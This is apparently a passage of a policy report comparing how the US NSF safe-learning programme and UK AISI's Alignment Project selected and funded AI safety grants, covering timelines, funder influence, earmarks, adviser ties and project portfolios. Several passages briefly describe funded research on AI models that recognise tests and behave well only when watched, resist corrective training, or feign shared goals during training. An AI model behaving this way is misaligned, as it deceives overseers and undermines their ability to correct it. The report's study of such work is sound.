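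Rejections are an imperfect measure of influence. Many of the 699 may have been so weak that any competent reader would have turned them down, leaving the sponsors little choice. The panel and the board chose among proposals that were all fairly strong. But the sponsors had to set a cutoff among 800 applications, and many reasonable ones were probably close to it. The published rules did not require an outside expert to read those applications.

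AISI told the sponsors to shortlist applications by "likelihood of funding success", which meant predicting what the panel and the board would approve. This may have limited the sponsors' freedom, because following the instruction would have meant setting aside some personal preferences. It could also have brought the partners' preferences into the first stage, if the sponsors knew those preferences and expected the partners' scores to count.

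### One week to read 800 applications

The deadline was 11:59 pm on 10 September 2025, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to announce the shortlist five working days later, on 17 September. In its updated answers to applicants, AISI changed the date to 18 September. By contrast, AISI allowed two to four weeks from each submission to decide on an expression of interest in its Challenge Fund.

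At the maximum length, 800 expressions of interest would contain nearly a million words. If one person spent 20 minutes on each, reading them all would take about 267 hours, or roughly a full week for seven people. AISI could have started during the six weeks that applications were open, but researchers often apply near the deadline. Seven people could have managed the task, but with little time for second opinions or discussion of difficult cases. AISI has not disclosed how many sponsors took part or how many people read each application.

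AISI also planned to notify applicants of final decisions between 5 and 19 November. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, 13 weeks after that period ended. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, had announced its own grant on 10 February. The decisions may still have been on time, because the timetable covered private notice to applicants, and the government may have delayed the publicity to present the awards and the new partners at the AI Impact Summit in India. AISI's announcement does not give the dates when applicants heard about the shortlist or the final decisions, so neither part of the timetable can be fully checked.

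### Safeguards on staff discretion

AISI set several limits on its staff. It published the criteria in advance and considered conflicts of interest from the expression-of-interest stage onwards. It kept sponsors off the final panel to prevent "advocacy bias", the temptation to argue for a proposal they had helped write, and did not let them tell applicants the outcome themselves. AISI published its answers to questions during the application period, with project details removed, so that nobody gained an advantage by asking privately.

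These rules protect the final assessment better than the shortlisting. Keeping the sponsors off the panel made the choice among 101 proposals fairer, but the sponsors had already judged the other 699 applications. Published criteria give applicants some idea of what matters, but two honest readers could easily disagree about whether an idea described in 500 words is innovative.

Conflict checks matter a great deal in alignment research because the field is small and AISI's researchers are likely to know many of the applicants. AISI had also planned an invitation-only alignment conference in London for 29 to 31 October, during the final assessment period. Such contact is normal among researchers and helps a funder learn about the field. But it also makes the rules on when a sponsor had to step aside important, and AISI did not explain them in its answers to applicants.

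Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. NSF sends applicants their reviews, but a researcher whom AISI rejected at the first stage could not check whether a reader had misunderstood the idea or ignored a criterion. The reason may have been the workload, since even 15 minutes of written comments on each of the 699 applications would have taken about 175 hours. Shortlisted applicants, by contrast, could discuss their ideas with a sponsor for several weeks.

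### Supervision after the award

AISI planned to supervise the winners closely. It would pay grants monthly, after the work was done, and only when researchers had reported on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases it might make one payment in advance. Researchers would typically have monthly calls with their Research Sponsor, though the frequency could vary with the project's size and length. The sponsor and the applicant settled this while revising the proposal, before the panel approved it.

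A team that could not finish its project would face a formal review, after which the funders might end the grant or ask for some of the money back. If the lead applicant moved to another university, the agreement would end. Researchers would own any intellectual property they created but would have to give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it. On launch day, AISI told applicants that the terms of the grant agreement were not negotiable, but two weeks later it changed this to "typically not negotiable".

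Neither NSF nor Coefficient Giving usually supervises this closely. Payment in arrears protects public money, and AISI had also used it in the Challenge Fund. The sponsor's monthly calls let an AISI researcher discuss the work and perhaps influence its direction. Both practices appear to come from the UK side of the partnership.

The partners had more say over the terms for the projects they funded. AISI told applicants that any publication restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to clarify the requirements before sharing results. It mentioned commercially sensitive information in projects with venture capital as one possible complication. A researcher could therefore apply to the call without knowing which funder's publication rules they would have to follow.

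Project length could also depend on who paid. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. These recommendations were flexible in practice, since the ELLIS Institute reported two years of support from DSIT, AISI's parent department. The CIFAR grants that Amii described last one year and can be extended for another.

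### The second round

In March 2026, AISI still expected to reopen applications that summer, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. By August, it considered a similar programme unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason and appears not to have announced a second round since. Applicants whom AISI had told they could revise their proposals for a future round have not yet been able to resubmit them.

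Several of the people behind the call had left by then. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving said he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start an alignment research non-profit while continuing to advise the institute. The founders of that non-profit, Resolution, also include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. Losing experienced staff would make a second round harder to run, but neither Irving nor AISI has linked the departures to the change of plan.

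Coefficient Giving, which funded the US call under its earlier name, is initially Resolution's only funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders have set aside a small budget for grants to alignment researchers outside Resolution. Some people who shortlisted applications for a government institute may therefore soon choose projects to fund with a private donor's money, without a public call's rules.

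## What the partners paid for and what they said about their influence

AISI's written rules let its funders score applications, and NSF's did not. Payments and public statements give some idea of what the partners did in practice. Payments are more reliable evidence than statements about influence. A recipient can contradict a donor who misstates a grant, but public bodies and donors both want people to believe that experts chose the projects on merit, whether or not they did.

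### A quarter of the US programme

Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the $20 million that NSF planned to spend. The donors' share of the money awarded is less certain, because NSF did not separate donor money from public money when it announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million. If the whole $5 million went into that round, it covered 46 percent of the total.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures probably made a single contribution, although NSF put both their logos on the call. Open Philanthropy usually recommended grants and Good Ventures paid them. For example, Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records a $1 million award from January 2024 that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy likewise "recommended" the $5 million for NSF, and neither philanthropy appears to have announced a second payment.

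NSF expected to make about 18 awards over two years, averaging $1.1 million each, so $5 million would pay for four or five of them, but nobody outside NSF can tell which ones. NSF told all winning teams to acknowledge partner support in their publications, and its sample wording credits both philanthropies with part of the funding. That suggests NSF pooled the money instead of assigning donors to particular projects.

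Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the money, but NSF chose the projects. Open Philanthropy could observe but had no vote, so the size of its share doesn't show how much it influenced individual awards. It did get public credit and information about the proposals. It may also have got a much larger programme than it could have funded alone. If NSF would not have run the call without the donors, as Hendrycks implied when he called their support essential, then their $5 million brought $15 million of public money into safety research. If NSF would have spent the $15 million on the same subject anyway, the donors added only four or five projects.

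NSF also prohibited voluntary cost sharing, in which a team promises to cover part of a project's cost itself. This closed off one way for private money to help an applicant. UK AISI allowed applicants to bring money from other sources if they declared it. An outside donor could therefore have made a favoured UK project cheaper for the coalition, although AISI told applicants that the amount they requested would not affect their chances if they justified it.

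### From £15 million to £27 million

The UK call had more than £15 million at its launch in July 2025 and £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, 47 percent of the increase and 21 percent of the total. The other £6.4 million came from some combination of Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy and perhaps the original partners. The AI Security Institute did not say how much came from each. Renaissance Philanthropy also helps administer OpenAI's grant, so it may be listed for that work rather than for a contribution.

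It is also unclear what the original £15 million included. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) listed the credits as an addition to the fund, while Transformer described computing from Amazon and Anthropic as part of the £15 million effort. The difference matters because researchers can spend credits only on computing. A team that trains language models might use £200,000 of them, but a mathematician working on a proof may need almost none. Credits therefore help experimental projects more, even if Amazon attached no conditions.

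OpenAI's grant and the Canadian contribution of a little over £500,000 come to about £6.2 million. Amazon's credits would raise that to about £11.2 million if the UK call's total includes them. AISI has not disclosed who paid the remaining £16 million to £21 million, or how much of it came from the British government. The private share of the UK call is therefore unknown, whereas in the US call it was about a quarter of the planned budget.

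### OpenAI's account of its role

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not "influence the existing process" but increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that AISI can fund. This is the most direct statement about influence from any partner in either call.

The timing supports it, since the government named OpenAI as a partner only when it announced the awards. OpenAI also mentioned a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. But neither OpenAI nor AISI has disclosed when their discussions began.

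OpenAI also did not disclose whether it chose which approved projects to fund, and it does not appear to have published its grant agreement.

The company's stated reasons for giving make such picking less likely. It wanted to support theoretical and exploratory work that might not fit any one organisation's plans, including research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. It named complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, all fields that AISI was already trying to attract, so it had little reason to interfere with the selection.

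A donor can change the portfolio a great deal without having any say over the ranking. At the average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. If OpenAI's account is right, AISI selected and ranked the projects through its own process, and OpenAI's money allowed it to fund more of the list.

### Moving the funding line

Suppose a panel ranks ten proposals that each need the same amount of money, and its budget covers the top six. A new partner then offers enough for two more grants. If the partner sets no conditions, the panel also funds proposals 7 and 8.

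Now suppose the partner earmarks its two grants for Canadian applicants, and the Canadian proposals are numbers 3, 8 and 10. The result depends on how the organisers combine the two pots of money. If they use the partner's money for proposals 3 and 8, that frees one of the six general grants for proposal 7, and the winners are the same as with unrestricted money. If they instead fund the top six from the general budget first and use the partner's money only for Canadian proposals that missed out, proposals 8 and 10 win and proposal 7 loses, despite ranking above both.

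| Partner's offer | How the organisers use it | Winning proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 6 |
| Two unrestricted grants | Continue down the list | 1 to 8 |
| Two grants for Canadians | Pay for the best Canadian proposals, including one already in the top six | 1 to 8 |
| Two grants for Canadians | Pay only for Canadian proposals outside the top six | 1 to 6, 8 and 10 |

An earmark therefore changes which proposals win only when the partner's money has to go to proposals that would have fallen below the cutoff had the money been unrestricted. Minimum standards like AISI's limit the effect further.

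### Canada's earmarked money

The Canadian contribution is the only one clearly earmarked in either call. In August 2025, Davidson announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to $1 million through CIFAR, "specifically" for Canadian research. The four one-year grants are worth $165,000 each, according to Brooks.

The four projects cost $660,000 in the first year. Extending all of them for a second year would bring the total to $1.32 million, more than the original commitment, while extending two would bring it to $990,000. CIFAR may therefore have to find more money or choose which projects to extend.

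CIFAR seems to have set the terms of these grants itself. AISI promised to tailor each award to the project's budget, but all four Canadian teams received the same amount for work ranging from game theory to particle physics. That amount, roughly £90,000 for the first year, is also near the bottom of AISI's range. CIFAR counts the projects among the 16 in its own safety programme.

The restriction was probably to Canadian research in general. Amii reported that all four recipients hold CIFAR's AI chairs, but Brooks gives that title to three of them and describes the fourth, Yonatan Kahn, only as a professor at the University of Toronto.

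Whether the earmark changed which proposals won depends on where the four ranked, and AISI has not published a ranking. If all four would have won anyway, CIFAR's money freed about £360,000 for other applicants in the first year, which is less than one average grant. If none would have, the earmark funded four projects in place of better-ranked ones elsewhere. Even then, the Canadian money was only about 2 percent of the £27 million.

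### Venture capital for companies

AISI planned to support universities and non-profits with grants, while companies could receive venture capital, which is money invested in exchange for a share of the business.

British subsidy law gave UK AISI one reason to separate public and private funding. According to AISI, an organisation that sells goods or services in a market might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the previous three financial years. Private investment could support a company that had exceeded this limit.

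Investors need a company to become more valuable, and none of AISI's five criteria measures that. For example, one start-up might plan to give away its software for monitoring AI systems, and another might plan to sell its own. A panel might prefer the first because more people would benefit, while an investor would probably prefer the second. AISI could recommend a company, but nobody could make investors buy shares in it, so funder discretion was unavoidable on this route.

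There is little sign that investors backed companies through the call. At the launch, Schmidt Sciences (2025) wrote that the project would "also seek venture capital", which suggests that the organisers had not yet secured all of it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that it would later share details such as the timing of offers. When AISI announced the 60 awards, it described the winners as grantees and did not mention any investments. If investors did back companies, neither their choices nor their terms are public.

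### Which terms are public

| Partner | Published contribution | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $5 million | May observe the review and see reports; grantees must acknowledge them |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | None, beyond its statement that it did not influence the process |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Up to $1 million | Canadian research only |
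| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in credits | Computing only |
| Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and the remaining UK partners | No individual amounts | None |

NSF put the donors' rights in the call itself, so applicants could read them before applying. UK AISI described its partners' rights only in general terms, warning companies, for example, that they would face "additional terms according to the requirements" of the funding partners without listing those requirements. Neither public body appears to have published its agreements with its partners, so the UK call could include an earmark as large as CIFAR's, or larger, without applicants knowing.

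### What the advisory board does

The Alignment Project has seven expert advisers. Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar are professors. Buck Shlegeris runs the non-profit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

The project's organisers and backers have described its advisory board's role in different ways. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which called the project "guided by" its advisers. Schmidt Sciences expected the advisers to guide the project's "strategy and vision", while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected them to guide its "direction and research focus". By February 2026 the UK government was calling the project "led by" the board. That is hard to take literally, because AISI ran the call and the published rules gave the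 advisers no part in selection.

Any influence the advisers had was most likely over the scope. Lincoln and Goldwasser both praised the project for seeking "provable guarantees" of alignment, which fits Irving's wish to recruit theorists. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* also invites work on AI control, which uses restrictions and monitoring to prevent harm from systems that may be misaligned. Redwood Research specialises in AI control. The advisers may have encouraged AISI to include these topics, or AISI may have picked advisers who already agreed with its plans, and the published descriptions of the board are consistent with both explanations.

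### Advisers with a stake in the outcome

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won a grant to develop an AI system called Scientist AI. The AI Security Institute listed the project first among three examples and named Bengio as LawZero's founder, but did not mention in that list that he advises the Alignment Project. An adviser who helps set the research focus could steer it towards his own organisation's work. But LawZero would have been a strong candidate under almost any call for alignment research, so its success is not evidence of favouritism.

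Kolter has ties to two of the partners, Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences calls him a grantee of its AI safety programme and has also supported Bengio's research. Transformer identified him as a member of OpenAI's board when the project began, almost seven months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. He might have helped bring the company in, though neither OpenAI nor AISI has suggested that he did. These ties would matter most if he had judged applications in which either partner had an interest.

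NSF had more specific rules for such cases. It barred the donors' employees from taking part in proposals and made applicants list everyone involved, including consultants, postdoctoral researchers and members of a project's advisory committee, so that NSF staff could avoid choosing reviewers with a conflict of interest. UK AISI kept Research Sponsors off the final panel but otherwise made only a general promise to consider conflicts. Its guidance contains no rule about advisers, and their organisations could apply.

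No public evidence shows that any adviser read, scored or voted on applications. AISI has not named the people who did, so advisers may have been among them. It could settle the question by naming the members of the panel and the board, and anyone who recused themselves from discussions of LawZero.

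## What kinds of projects were funded

NSF's staff decided the US awards, and AISI's staff made most of the rejections in the UK call. If either group or its private partners had strong preferences, the winning projects may reflect them. The portfolios can be compared by the systems the projects study (physical systems such as robots, vehicles or infrastructure, machine learning in general, or language models and other generative models) and by their methods (mathematical theory, experiment or social science). They can also be compared by whether the projects deal with models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, a central concern of the AI safety writing that NSF's call echoes.

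### NSF's first 11 awards

Most of the first US projects concern machines that move or control something. The table classifies all 11, using the titles and short summaries NSF published when it announced them.

| Institutions | Subject | System | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | A monitor that intervenes when a robot or car is about to act unsafely | Physical | Not stated |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems under rare events | Physical | Experiment |
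| Pennsylvania | Robots that learn by trial and error within safety limits | Physical | Theory and experiment |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Physical | Theory |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Physical | Experiment |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Safety verification for autonomous systems | Physical | Theory |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | General | Theory and experiment |
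| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Learning safely in unknown environments | General | Not stated |
| Wisconsin | Detecting data unlike the training data | General | Not stated |
| Harvard | Assurances for systems such as ChatGPT | Generative | Theory |
| UCLA, Illinois | Safety constraints on generated sequences | Generative | Theory |

Six projects clearly concern physical systems. The Michigan and Pennsylvania–Berkeley projects could also be counted because they study standard robotics topics, but NSF doesn't name a particular machine in its summaries of them. NSF names a generative model only in its summary of Harvard's project. The UCLA–Illinois project can also be classed as work on generative models because its title refers to "sequential generation", the way a language model produces text piece by piece.

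Six of the 11 projects promise mathematical guarantees or verification, and none uses social science. Every winner is a university or a university's research arm. Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Illinois each belong to two winning teams.

None of the summaries clearly describes a model that pursues unintended goals, although NSF had listed this in its call among the failures it wanted to prevent. Harvard's summary comes closest, with its aim that systems should not "stray from their intended behavior". The UCLA–Illinois team hopes for several benefits, including aligning AI with human values. NSF wrote these summaries for a press release, and the full proposals may contain more about the problem.

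### Three of the US projects

The Harvard project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, aims to develop ways of deploying generative AI with mathematical assurances, along with checks and fail-safes. Safe behaviour has no exact definition for a chatbot, but a theorist can prove something about a safeguard instead. For example, it may be possible to prove that a filter will miss at most one harmful answer in a thousand, provided that future requests resemble those used to calibrate it. That condition is hard to meet because users keep inventing new requests.

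The Nebraska–Augusta team works on verification in the older engineering tradition. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid. The team wants to combine qualitative and quantitative methods. A qualitative method determines whether the car can ever leave its lane under the stated assumptions, while a quantitative method estimates how likely or how severe the failure is. A yes-or-no answer alone can be unhelpful, since almost any real car could leave its lane in some extreme case, and an engineer needs to know whether that would happen once in a hundred trips or once in a billion.

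The University of Virginia's project, CRASH, looks for failures by experiment. The team uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, to create rare but realistic traffic situations that are difficult for self-driving software. When the software fails, the researchers improve it to prevent the same failure. NSF's exclusion of security research did not rule out the project, despite the word "adversarial" in its full title, because the adversary is simulated traffic rather than a saboteur.

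### The second US round

NSF had about $9.1 million of its planned $20 million left after the first round. That would pay for about nine more projects at the first round's average of $991,000. NSF does not appear to have announced the second group together, as it did the first. Two of the second-round awards are listed on CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers. Both started in October 2024 and run for three years.

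Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University leads a project on self-driving vehicles in near-collisions. A CPS-VO poster list links Bo Han of George Mason University to the same award. The team does "whitebox" testing, which means the researchers can look inside the software. If a car brakes too late, they can try to trace the mistake to one module, such as object detection or route planning, and repair it.

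Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, leads the other project, which combines learning methods that use a mathematical model of the system with methods that learn from experience alone. The abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, opens with systems "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities" and criticises tests on "a fixed test set". Both phrases come from NSF's call, which closely matches the 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. Language from an AI safety paper therefore introduces a project that uses control theory and formal methods. The call clearly influenced how the applicants described their work, but an abstract can't show whether it changed the work itself.

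These two awards are a poor guide to the rest of the second round. CPS-VO collects research on physical systems, so a project on chatbots is less likely to appear there. Only one of the 133 poster titles on its list mentions language models.

### How the researchers saw the programme

In February 2025, the ASSET Center for Trustworthy AI at the University of Pennsylvania hosted a one-day meeting for the programme's lead investigators and other AI safety researchers. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the aim was to discuss safety themes from the wider machine learning community and "broaden the scope" of the programme. The organisers evidently thought the programme covered only part of the field.

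*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* says the early focus was on autonomous systems because the need for safety is particularly evident there. The organisers considered safety no less important for chatbots and for AI that recommends treatments to doctors, but "less well-defined", because its meaning depends on the context. A car that hits a pedestrian has clearly failed, but a blunt answer to a medical question might be fine for a doctor and harmful for a frightened patient.

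The organisers also wanted to change the priorities of machine learning research. Their full report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), states that designers of learning algorithms have traditionally put accuracy first and proposes a "safety-first" agenda instead. The workshop took place after NSF had made both rounds of awards, so its conclusions could not have affected the selection.

### Ten of the 60 UK projects

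AISI's first 60 projects come from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, while the applications came from 42. AISI named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. This report does not count the projects by discipline, country or type of institution because the full list of awardees, which AISI's announcement links to, could not be found. The table covers only ten projects that AISI or the winners' institutions and funders have described.

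| Lead researchers or organisation | Subject | System | Method | Unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | An AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses | Language models | Experiment | Yes |
| Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, ELLIS Institute | Whether models notice that they are being tested | Language models | Not stated | Yes |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimating very rare failures | Language models | Theory | No |
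| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Whether corrective training can be trusted | General | Theory and experiment | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Safety when several AI systems work together | General | Theory | Yes |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | How training can produce a misaligned system | General | Theory | Yes |
| John Duchi and colleagues, Stanford | Data that reflect people's honest preferences | General | Not stated | Partly |
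| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, Yale and MIT | Economic rules for AI systems | General | Social science | Partly |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | More predictable training | General | Theory and experiment | Partly |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Physics data for testing theories of learning | General | Experiment | No |

Five of the ten projects are Canadian, four are American and one is German. Eight are at universities, one at a research institute and one at a non-profit. None is British, although a British institute ran the call, which suggests that the ten are not representative. AISI picked its three examples to illustrate the portfolio's range, and earmarked money paid for the four university projects in Canada.

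The sample suggests that physical systems are probably less common in the UK portfolio than in NSF's first round. If 15 of the 60 projects were about robots, vehicles or infrastructure, a random draw of ten would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time. The ten were not drawn at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to be easier to supervise. It tracks the source and trustworthiness of information on the web so that the model can separate facts from opinions. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or follow a hidden agenda.

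Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. With their colleagues, they plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to make an AI system forget. For example, an inventor may want to sell a secret but be unable to show it to a buyer without giving it away. The buyer's AI system could inspect the secret, report whether it is worth the price, and then forget it unless the buyer pays. A human adviser could not credibly promise to forget, so economists' usual models do not cover such cases.

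Silverstein and Ganguli work on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Ordinary training resembles a ball that rolls downhill, loses energy to friction and stops in a valley. There may be many valleys, and it is hard to predict where the ball will stop. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method in which the ball loses no energy and keeps moving. Its position follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to predict the outcome of training and steer it towards solutions that are more complex but better aligned.

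The Stanford team will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably count that as a capabilities externality. AISI funded the project anyway, and none of its five published criteria required assessors to penalise such side effects.

The Canadian projects apply methods from statistics, game theory and physics. Jiang's project addresses rare failures, which ordinary testing needs enormous samples to detect. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million attempts without a failure. Brooks reported that Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. Kahn will generate data from simulated particle physics. Because he knows the quantities that produced the data, he can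 check whether a model has learned them, which is impossible with text from the internet.

Other projects deal with misalignment more directly. Kong will study whether further training is enough to correct a model that resists, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. Amii said such a model might take undesirable shortcuts or depart from its purpose without the user's knowledge. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. The ELLIS Institute will use its grant to employ five full-time researchers to study whether models recognise when they are being tested, which could let them behave well only while someone is checking.

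### Early results

The US projects have had longer to produce results. In slides from March 2025, Xiang (2025) reported on the Nebraska–Augusta team's progress in making neural networks easier to verify. The team had been combining several small networks into a larger structure and compressing networks without making them less trustworthy. Verification becomes much harder as a network grows, so smaller networks may let the team analyse systems it otherwise could not. The slides' annual progress section covered verification, one of the project's three aims. The others are a new language for specifying safety and methods for assessing whole systems.

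*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an early paper from the UK call, appeared in September, seven months after AISI announced the awards. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. Developers can use it to teach the model how a well-behaved AI system would act. The paper acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, which was not a partner in the UK call. A private donor and the government institute therefore independently supported researchers on the same paper. This suggests some overlap in what the two funders look for, although the co-authors may have brought separate grants for different work.

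### Why the portfolios differ

The two portfolios are more alike in method than in subject. Theory is prominent in both, but five of the ten UK projects directly address unintended goals and three more partly do, while NSF's first 11 include two borderline cases. Several differences between the calls could explain this difference in subject.

#### Scope

The UK call's scope nearly rules out ordinary work on vehicle safety. UK AISI asked how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions that they may attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Vehicle safety work mostly deals with errors, such as a car mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, rather than dangerous actions that the car attempts. The scope also helps explain the variety of disciplines. The institute said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates".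 It suggested applying robust mechanism design to alignment and cited a 2005 paper by Bergemann and Morris, who later won a grant.

The call's scope explains the US portfolio less well. NSF invited work on systems that competently achieve the wrong objectives and allowed projects on language models, so an alignment project could have qualified. The required sections on components and validation suited engineers better but did not exclude other applicants.

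#### Eligibility

NSF accepted applications only from US institutions, which would have excluded LawZero, the four Canadian professors and the ELLIS Institute. But the other four UK projects are led from American universities that could have applied to NSF. None of these four projects is about a physical system, and all of them deal at least partly with misalignment. Most of the difference in subject therefore remains when the comparison is restricted to US institutions.

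#### Who applied

NSF's call probably attracted many researchers who already worked with its computing directorate. Vamvoudakis and Xiang, for example, both appear on the CPS-VO poster list with other NSF grants for cyber-physical systems. Applicants had only three months between the call's publication and the first deadline. Researchers like these already knew how to write an NSF proposal, while an economist who had never applied to the directorate would have had much more to learn.

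The AI Security Institute (AISI) made a greater effort to attract newcomers. On the government's grants website, it invited people "just beginning to explore" the subject, and the first stage required only a short application. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The difference between the two applicant pools is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the agencies can measure it because NSF does not appear to have published the number or subjects of its applications.

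#### The timing of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months before NSF published its call and six months before the first deadline. Hendrycks mentioned a year of negotiation, so the partners had probably settled much of the scope before the release. Many applicants would also have been continuing research they had planned earlier. By the time the UK call opened in July 2025, researchers had spent more than two years studying chatbots and had much more evidence of models deceiving users or recognising when they were being tested.

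Public attention shifted to chatbots faster than the funded research did. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) introduced one of Pennsylvania's two projects with the spread of ChatGPT and its competitors, and the GRASP Lab used the same introduction for the other. NSF's summaries of the projects do not mention chatbots.

The second US round partly tests this explanation. Its deadline was in January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release, so if timing was decisive, more of its projects should concern language models. Neither of the two projects listed on CPS-VO does, but that website would probably miss any that do. A complete list of second-round awards would show whether the subjects changed while the call's text and NSF's review process stayed the same.

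#### The reviewers

NSF's reviewers may have preferred familiar engineering projects, and AISI's Research Sponsors may have preferred theory, though there is more evidence for the second possibility. *Sequent*, written by the founders of the non-profit Resolution and apparently named after its earlier name, argues that AI companies rely too heavily on experiments and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The founders were excited about areas including mechanism design, Scientist AI and the estimation of low-probability events, which match the projects of Bergemann and Morris, LawZero and Jiang.

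However, the founders published this after the awards, so the applications may have influenced their interests. Some founders had also helped run the call, so its advertised themes could explain the match as easily as the shortlisting could.

### Why lists of winners cannot isolate the effect of review

For any two types of project, the ratio of winners equals the ratio of applicants multiplied by the ratio of success rates. A list of awards gives only the ratio of winners, which many combinations of the other two ratios could produce.

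NSF's first round funded two projects on generative models and nine on other subjects. The table gives three hypothetical sets of applications that would all produce this result.

| Generative proposals | Their success rate | Other proposals | Their success rate | Winners | More successful type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 90 | 10% | 2 and 9 | Neither |
| 100 | 2% | 45 | 20% | 2 and 9 | Other subjects |
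| 10 | 20% | 150 | 6% | 2 and 9 | Generative models |

In the second case, a researcher who saw only the funded proposals might wrongly conclude that few people had proposed work on generative models. In the third, the researcher might accuse NSF of neglecting a subject it had favoured.

Even the success rates would not prove that reviewers were biased. The proposals on generative models might have been weaker, perhaps because applicants had less time to develop a new subject. Testing for bias would require the rejected proposals, the reviewers' ratings and ideally a fresh assessment by people who did not know which proposals were funded. NSF has the proposals and ratings, and Open Philanthropy may have seen many of them as an observer.

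For the UK call, AISI could publish how many of the 800 applications, the 101 on the shortlist and the 60 winners came from each field, without identifying any unsuccessful applicant. If economists made up a tenth of the applicants but a quarter of the shortlist, for example, the Research Sponsors' decisions would be worth examining. If economists' share rose only among the winners, the panel, the board or the funders' own scores would be more likely explanations.

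## How other calls by the same and similar funders compare

Other calls by the same funders give some idea of what each would have chosen under a different arrangement. Open Philanthropy ran its own call for technical safety research in 2025. NSF had already shared a programme with Amazon, and AISI had run a grant scheme with Britain's research councils.

### Open Philanthropy choosing alone

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months, twice NSF's budget for its two-year programme. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, so the largest could equal Open Philanthropy's entire contribution to NSF. They could fund anything from computing credits to the launch of a new research organisation.

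Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks and asked promising applicants for their research plans and budgets. For a small grant, that information and a short video call would probably be enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, but staff hoped to decide on any proposal within about two months. Technical advisers had helped draw up the topics, but no step required outside reviewers.

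Open Philanthropy listed 21 topics. Five concern attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and five concern subtle misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Seven are about making models more transparent, mostly by examining their internal workings. The other four cover theory, conceptual questions and entirely new approaches. Open Philanthropy marked eight topics as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, so staff expertise shaped the call's scope as well as the choice of projects.

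### Would it have chosen NSF's winners?

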